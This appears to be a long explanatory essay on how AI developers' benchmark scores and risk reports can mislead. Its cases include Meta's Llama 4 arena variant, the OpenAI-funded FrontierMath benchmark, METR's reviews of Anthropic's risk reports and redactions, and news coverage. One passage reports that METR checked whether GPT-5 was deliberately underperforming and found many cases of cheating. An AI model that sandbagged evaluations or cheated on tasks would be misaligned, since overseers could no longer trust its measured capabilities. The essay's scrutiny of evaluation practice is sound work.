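A developer can also publish a score for a version of the model that its customers cannot get. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that Maverick, one of the models, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

A few days later, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 contests for public inspection and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came 32nd, below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

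Random error is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places, since identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had only four models between them in the ranking. The experimental version was probably much better at winning votes. Some of its appeal came from presentation. The Decoder reported that it dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as the length and formatting of answers.

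Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had called the model experimental, but it found no indication from Meta that the score did not apply to the free version. Readers who noticed the word "experimental" could not tell from it how much the difference mattered.

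Readers can check whether the tested model is the one being sold by comparing its exact name with the product's. Arena's 2026 rules help by requiring a developer that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.

### More computing time and better tools

Companies can give their models very different amounts of help on the same benchmark. A developer might let its own model work longer or use a better harness, then compare the result with a rival's score from a plainer setup. The effect can be large, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it raised the token limit in its hacking exercise.

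Allowing repeated attempts can raise a score even more. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 40%. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Both scores are accurate, but comparing the 92% with a rival's single-attempt score doesn't show which model is better.

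Developers can reasonably argue that they should test a model with the tools its customers will use. A shared harness may also handicap a model whose developer trained it to work differently. Both are good reasons to publish a score from the developer's preferred setup, but they do not justify comparing it with a rival's score from a weaker setup without disclosing the difference. A fair comparison would give each model a similar budget of time or money, or state how much time or money each result took.

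Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and the source of the rivals' scores, but these are often unreported. Some of the largest gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published results concern these settings. In their collection, the maximum output length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agentic benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, the evaluation plan and its limits were missing for every combination.

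### Training on material that resembles the test

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many test questions appear. A model may therefore have memorised the answers without anybody intending it. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, note that two popular benchmarks drew their questions from mathematics contests and practice exams available online. They also cite studies in which models that did well on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, did significantly worse when researchers altered the questions.

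A developer can raise its model's score by training on material similar to the test, even without using any of the test questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on data containing different proportions of Arena conversations. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with questions from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that it had mainly learned to do well on this kind of test.

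LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the main leaderboard. But two tests can rank ordinary models in nearly the same order and still score a model differently if its developer trained it for one of them. The experiment therefore does not show how much the same training would raise a score on Arena itself.

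Companies do not have equal access to this training material. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's 19.2%. Private testing adds to a company's share. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, their share of user requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena's 2026 policy still provides for sharing private-test conversations with the developer to help it improve its models. That may produce better products, but it also gives companies that test often more training material.

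A fresh test of the same kind cannot expose this technique, because the model really is better at that kind of test. Outsiders need to rewrite the questions or measure the same skill with a benchmark that looks different. Keeping questions secret also helps, but only partly. In the simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built, moving from public to private benchmarks brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few, where the private version weighted skills that users cared less about more heavily. The researchers present this result as a hypothesis to investigate in real markets.

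### Designing or paying for the benchmark

The designer of a benchmark decides what counts as good performance. A company that sells a coding assistant might build a test from its customers' most common tasks. The test could be realistic and still favour the company's assistant, because the company has already tuned it on similar work. Readers can check whether the assistant does unusually well on this test compared with other coding tests, and whether outsiders can inspect a sample of the tasks.

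There is also a case for letting companies with a stake in the results pay for benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that only very hard questions can now distinguish the best models, and that few experts can write them, so the cost rises steeply as models improve. A benchmark maker captures only part of the value it creates for the public, so it will tend to invest too little. If AI companies did not pay, some demanding benchmarks might never exist. Some of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform where such experts work, and such a business benefits when people believe that experts are scarce.

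Bansal and Maini tested whether firms that sell training data might favour their clients' models when they also rank models. They simulated two such firms, using GPT-4o as the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at the other. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two copies' answers to 805 requests. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49.3% of the time, which is close to a tie.

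The experiment used AI systems instead of human experts, and it cannot show which judge was closer to the truth. The copy trained on Claude's answers may actually have been better. But the two simulated firms acted in good faith and leaked no test questions, so the experiment somewhat supports the concern. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial incentives.

Arena, too, now earns money from companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena has to keep winning their business. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

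Arena's users cast the votes and its ranking code is public, so its staff could not easily raise a customer's score directly. They have more discretion over the rules for private testing, how often each model appears and when a model is retired. Before Arena sold evaluations, Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. None of this shows that a paying customer has received favourable treatment, but outsiders checking for it should examine how Arena makes these discretionary decisions.

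### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions.

The mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, according to a LessWrong post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI gave permission to reveal the partnership shortly before the announcement. Epoch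 AI then named OpenAI publicly but did not say who owned the problems or who could see them.

In its reply to another LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. Its contract had limited what it could say, but Epoch AI wrote that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors. It also disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. OpenAI staff denied having used the problems to guide o3's development.

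Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement. Even a company that kept its promise could use the problems to choose between variants of a model, which would produce the best-of-many effect. Rivals without access to the problems could not do the same, so the comparison would be uneven.

Epoch AI's main safeguard was a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Its early statements implied that this set already existed, but the project's leader later said the team was still working on it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer criticised the eventual terms. Epoch AI would write 50 more problems and keep the solutions from OpenAI, but OpenAI would own and see the problem statements. Romer had wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

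Withholding the solutions protects the benchmark more than Romer's criticism suggests, because a company can't simply train on the official answers. But a determined company that has the questions can still hire mathematicians to solve them or to write similar ones. A set that OpenAI could not see at all would have dealt with both problems.

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to tell the public from the outset. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page for the first version of the benchmark's hardest tier, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Only 12 of the 350 problems in that version of FrontierMath are public. Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the other 338, which it calls private, meaning hidden from the public, but OpenAI can see some of them.

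Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's questions weakens it, while publishing the procedures behind it makes it more trustworthy. This helps explain what went wrong with FrontierMath. Its questions had to stay secret, but disclosing its funder would have let contributors and readers judge the arrangement for themselves.

Epoch AI now labels that first version of Tier 4 as old. It has also started a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes them as problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can check. No sponsor can hold the answers to these in advance. A developer could still use far more computing time than its rivals, or announce its successes without saying how many problems it tried.

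### How often outside scores agree

The most general check on a developer's score is for somebody else to run the test. Reuel and colleagues found that different organisations' scores often diverge, based on 181 cases, though in 87 of them the scores agreed to within the study's 5% threshold. Only 7.2% of all the model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party showed a gap above that threshold between parties, but many of the pairs probably lacked directly comparable scores.

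When the two tests agree, a high score is less likely to be due to luck or a substituted model, but both tests could still share a bias, such as training on similar questions. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the threshold ignores random error and two honest runs of a short benchmark can differ by more than 5%. It would help to know which party reported the higher score, since random error should lower developers' scores as often as it raises them, while flattering choices should mostly raise them. Better elicitation would also raise them, so even a consistent pattern would need a closer look at the settings.

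Results reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and on general ones, at 12.5%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Readers most need independent results on agentic benchmarks, because tools, time limits and repeated attempts can change those scores most.

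## What have outside reviewers found when they checked developers' risk reports?

Developers usually want their models to score highly. On tests of dangerous abilities, however, they have a reason to understate what a model can do, because a model that crosses a capability threshold may need new safeguards, restricted access or a later release.

Sometimes a developer has reason both to promote an ability and to understate it. A model that writes and tests software well is valuable to customers, but it can also speed up AI research, which may leave people less time to find and fix problems in each new model. The developer therefore has a reason to stress this skill in its launch announcement and the skill's limits in its risk report. Both documents could be accurate, since the announcement could give the model's best scores and the risk report could describe the tasks it still fails. The incentive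 to understate is not always the stronger one, however. An alarming result can make a model look powerful, and a developer that missed a real danger would face the consequences later.

### How a result can stay below a threshold

The simplest way to understate a model's dangerous capabilities is to stop testing early. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards once its model completes half of a set of research tasks. The model completes 35% with basic tools but would complete 60% with better tools and more time. A team that stops after the basic test can accurately report 35% and conclude that the model is below the threshold. The same team would probably have kept working if the developer had been trying to win a benchmark comparison. Readers therefore need as much detail about how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities for a low dangerous-capability score as for a high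 commercial score.

Developers also run out of hard tests. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer may then ask its own staff how capable the model is. They know the model well, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey by METR (2026) about AI tools at work, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

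The wording of a threshold also affects whether a model crosses it. A model that does nine tenths of a researcher's job has not "fully automated" it. A threshold of "twice as fast" needs a baseline. Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points on an index in one year and 15 the next, before AI gave its researchers much help, and now gain 26 points a year. That is more than twice the earlier average but only 1.7 times the pace of the faster year. Anyone who can choose the baseline after seeing the result can therefore decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

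### The February 2026 report and its survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that AI research could serve as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

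Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

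Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them, and then wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It had explained in the model's system card that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But Anthropic followed up only with these five, so nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

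The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule "out or in" ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of participants minor problems. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, which it expected from its own randomised trials with software developers.

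METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before that point. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could become dangerously fast even if humans still chose the overall direction. Anthropic also had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, although METR thought this was probably true.

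METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's original report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. If the next model is harmful, a developer that reasons this way would learn of its mistake only after release.

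In April 2026, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. One correction concerned the claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR's more accurate wording was that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% and one did not directly answer. The other correction was to add the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements, because the question staff had answered included it.

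After these corrections, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from its updated review. It raised its rating of how Anthropic presented the evidence but kept its main criticisms of the reasoning. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR received it.

Anthropic deserves some credit in this case because it had already disclosed the five initial answers in the system card, gave METR a non-public document with some of the evidence behind its claims, and let METR publish a critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed. METR was more positive about a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

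### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models already scored near the maximum on its best tests. It also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that flags dangerous requests. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, but a reviewer who only read them would have had little chance of finding a gap that the company itself had missed.

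Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also introduced an updated threshold for automated AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in the company's July policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to growth in computing power or other resources. This threshold covers the case METR raised in the spring, because AI can double the pace of progress without fully automating anyone's job.

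In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, which it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

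The public and private statements do not contradict each other, because a company can believe that it is probably below a threshold and still consider it plausible that it is above. But the public wording, "not yet", left out how close the estimate was, which made the result look safer. If the best estimate was 1.97 and its error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded the threshold of 2 would be about 46%. If the company had good reason to think the estimate too high and lowered it to 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%.

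METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. Anthropic had written in February that its risk reports would need to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident that its model could not automate research. Acknowledging that a model may have crossed the threshold therefore means more work for the company, even when the immediate risk is low.

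The review came 16 weeks after the date the report's assessment covered. If models were improving at twice the old rate, they advanced about as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in 32. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

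### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. As in its other work, METR took no payment but used the developer's models free of charge, here mostly to analyse data.

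METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to, so its conclusions depended on scores Anthropic had measured. Overstating every model's score by the same amount would not have changed the estimated rate of improvement. But if Anthropic had become better at elicitation over the period, some of the apparent acceleration could have come from the testing rather than from better models.

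Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement applies to tasks that can be clearly defined and graded. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could put them on the same timeline as public models.

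| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's models on the index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models. The estimate depends even more on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore could not settle whether Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, as the estimate of 1.9 implies, or had barely changed.

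METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress might have been faster than the index showed, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or rival developers might have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic had. A slow period for Anthropic just before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. This matters because the company's threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate.

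Outsiders could check some of this because METR published a chart of the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew the chart with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the data also fitted a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The scores of unreleased models made a jump with no change in pace less plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic thus held evidence that changed the answer, and outsiders could see it only because the company had let METR publish the unreleased models' scores.

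METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Factors other than AI, such as hiring, probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. By October 2026, METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life".

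Staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the effect on progress could be much smaller even if the figure is right. For example, if half the time needed for an advance is researchers' work and the other half is waiting for training runs, making only the researchers' work 12 times faster would make the whole process about 1.8 times faster.

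In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had worked on a similar problem as an outsider. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, researchers' output is only one of the factors that affect how fast models improve.

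Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one interprets these figures. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw no redacted material, concludes from the published assessment that it has. A stricter reader could object that the central benchmark estimate is slightly below two. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which would not be enough if the policy required AI to cause the whole doubling. By Cotra's summary, however, the policy requires only that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause.

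In its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic itself told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reports that this was the same week METR published. Investors may see the faster research that a risk report treats as a warning as a reason to buy shares.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and they include a table of what they saw but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability developers get from the same computing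 power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The press still had a simple number to report, which AP (2026) published the same day.

According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that doing so made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

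Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since data on what speeds up AI research would be useful to rivals, and people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly also have reason to keep it private. But a company could give the same reason for withholding nearly any evidence about how quickly its models are improving, including evidence that would embarrass it. METR saw the material and could have objected, but it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Readers therefore have to trust either the company's account of its motives or METR's willingness to challenge it.

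It is unclear whether the missing evidence would raise or lower an outsider's estimate. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than it could publish. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain, so a second team with full access might have reached a different figure in good faith. Outsiders can currently rework the published benchmark scores, but they cannot repeat the judgement that led most of the original team to settle on a figure of two.

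METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew this part of the investigation halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The timing makes it less likely that Anthropic was suppressing a known result. Still, the withdrawal left the public with no outside check on a figure directly relevant to how seriously a developer takes safety.

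METR disclosed a possible conflict of its own. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, but they cannot judge whether it affected a particular interpretation when the evidence behind that interpretation is missing.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

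METR had published its review of another part of the August report two weeks earlier, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. The August report already included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but that can hardly serve as an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

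Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented, including an improvement to their methodology, but did not change any conclusion. They expected future work to have different terms.

The company had broader power over the October review but left the text intact, while in November it used a narrower right to remove most of the key evidence. Subject matter probably explains much of the difference. A reviewer can criticise the reasoning in a safety argument without publishing many trade secrets, but can't explain how fast a company's research is moving without describing the research. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has interfered. A veto can also influence a review without being used, if reviewers avoid criticisms they expect the company to reject.

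METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 involved fewer important redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed them as some long extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of questions METR asked OpenAI to find out whether its test results could be misleading. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

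According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, although the review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleadingly low. Asking the developer is a sensible way to look for weak elicitation, because the developer knows things about a model's training that no outside test will reveal. But METR was relying partly on OpenAI's own assurances, and readers could not see their full wording.

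## How do developers' reports shape what the public believes?

Few people read a system card or a risk report. Most learn about an AI model from a headline, a launch post or a colleague who saw one of them. A caveat in the original document therefore affects public belief only if somebody passes it on.

### From announcement to headline

Coverage of METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much a news summary can leave out. The summary of AP's story said that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and credited "an independent monitoring group". This was a fair summary of the main finding, but people who read only that did not learn how uncertain the number was, or that Anthropic had measured the scores behind it and redacted much of the other evidence.

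A developer's reported score can influence buyers, investors and regulators. In Dave and colleagues' map of AI evaluation, scores reach buyers directly through leaderboards and indirectly through news about scores and incidents. When investors favour high scorers, every developer has more reason to chase high scores. Regulators can learn more than the press if the law requires developers to report to them, but US federal policy required this only until 2025. The map describes plausible channels but does not measure how much each one matters.

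Companies also word a claim differently for different readers, as Anthropic did when it described its faster research in its risk report and then to prospective investors. American law lets investors sue over misleading statements and omissions in a share offering, so a company has a strong reason to include warnings there that it could leave out of a launch post.

Research on news coverage suggests that journalists often take their lead from the companies they cover. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and reporters now have far more experience with AI companies, so the proportions may have changed.

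Evidence from health reporting suggests that caveats are likely to disappear in press releases. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what an animal study meant for people, 86% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and journalists may independently overstate the same findings. But if AI coverage works the same way, a developer has considerable control over which caveats the public hears.

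### Why the first number matters

OpenAI's 25.2% score for o3 on FrontierMath dominated discussion of the model's mathematical ability for months, because hardly anyone outside the company could test it. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after announcing it, and Epoch AI then measured a score of about 10%. The first score could still have been accurate, because OpenAI may have used more computing time and a better harness, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. Even 10% was five times the previous best, so OpenAI was right that o3 was a large advance, but its announcement gave a misleading idea of what customers would get.

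The developer largely decides how long such a gap lasts, since it chooses who may test a model before release and when they may publish. If an outside evaluator has a month of early access and permission to publish on launch day, reporters can print its score alongside the developer's. If the evaluator has to wait for the public release, its result will usually come out after the launch stories. Journalists who depend on early access have the same reason as evaluators to stay on good terms with the developer.

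Later corrections may not fully undo a first impression. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A company's benchmark score is much better evidence than a wheel, so readers are right to give it some weight. The experiment suggests that they may keep doing so after they have a good reason to stop, but it did not involve technical claims or later corrections.

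### Do readers discount interested sources?

The company's interest wouldn't matter much if readers corrected for it themselves, and doctors do so to some extent. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials, but they also trusted company-funded trials less. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

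The doctors discounted company trials at every level of rigour. This protects them from weak trials but also leads them to undervalue good ones. If buyers treated AI developers' tests the same way, a developer that paid for a careful test would get less credit for it and might see less reason to pay for another.

Disclosure can also change what the interested party says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates raised their suggestions by about four dollars on average when they knew that the volunteers would learn about this incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice more heavily,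 but not by enough to offset the increase, and they earned less than volunteers who knew nothing about the conflict.

The researchers suggested that advisers in the coin-jar experiment felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. But those advisers could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who had a choice often turned down the conflicting incentive when they would have to disclose it. An AI evaluator that can refuse a developer's fee may therefore respond better to a disclosure rule than the coin-jar advisers did.

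Applying these results to AI involves some guesswork. A doctor who distrusts a company's trial can often look for another one, but Reuel and colleagues found that very few AI benchmark results had a second source. Readers of a system card also need to know whether to adjust a result up or down, since developers have reason to overstate some abilities and understate others. It is unclear whether buyers, reporters or officials make these adjustments, but a researcher could test this cheaply by showing them the same evaluation attributed to different funders.

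### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Developers now also report scientific discoveries by their models, which the public may take as evidence of what AI can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that top scientists had told the company its new models produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) quotes this claim and predicts that experts will struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

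One such dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and compared the system's pattern of repeated DNA to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues' *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by six Anthropic employees, describes what happened when Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats next to an unusual enzyme, compared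 the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and flagged the system, which the report names ART, for human review. The scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the different ways Anthropic described Claude's share of the work. In the announcement, the company said its scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". In the technical report, the scientists explained that the first search ran without human intervention, but that they directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. They also acknowledged that they had not shown the enzyme to be active and did not know what the system does for the virus.

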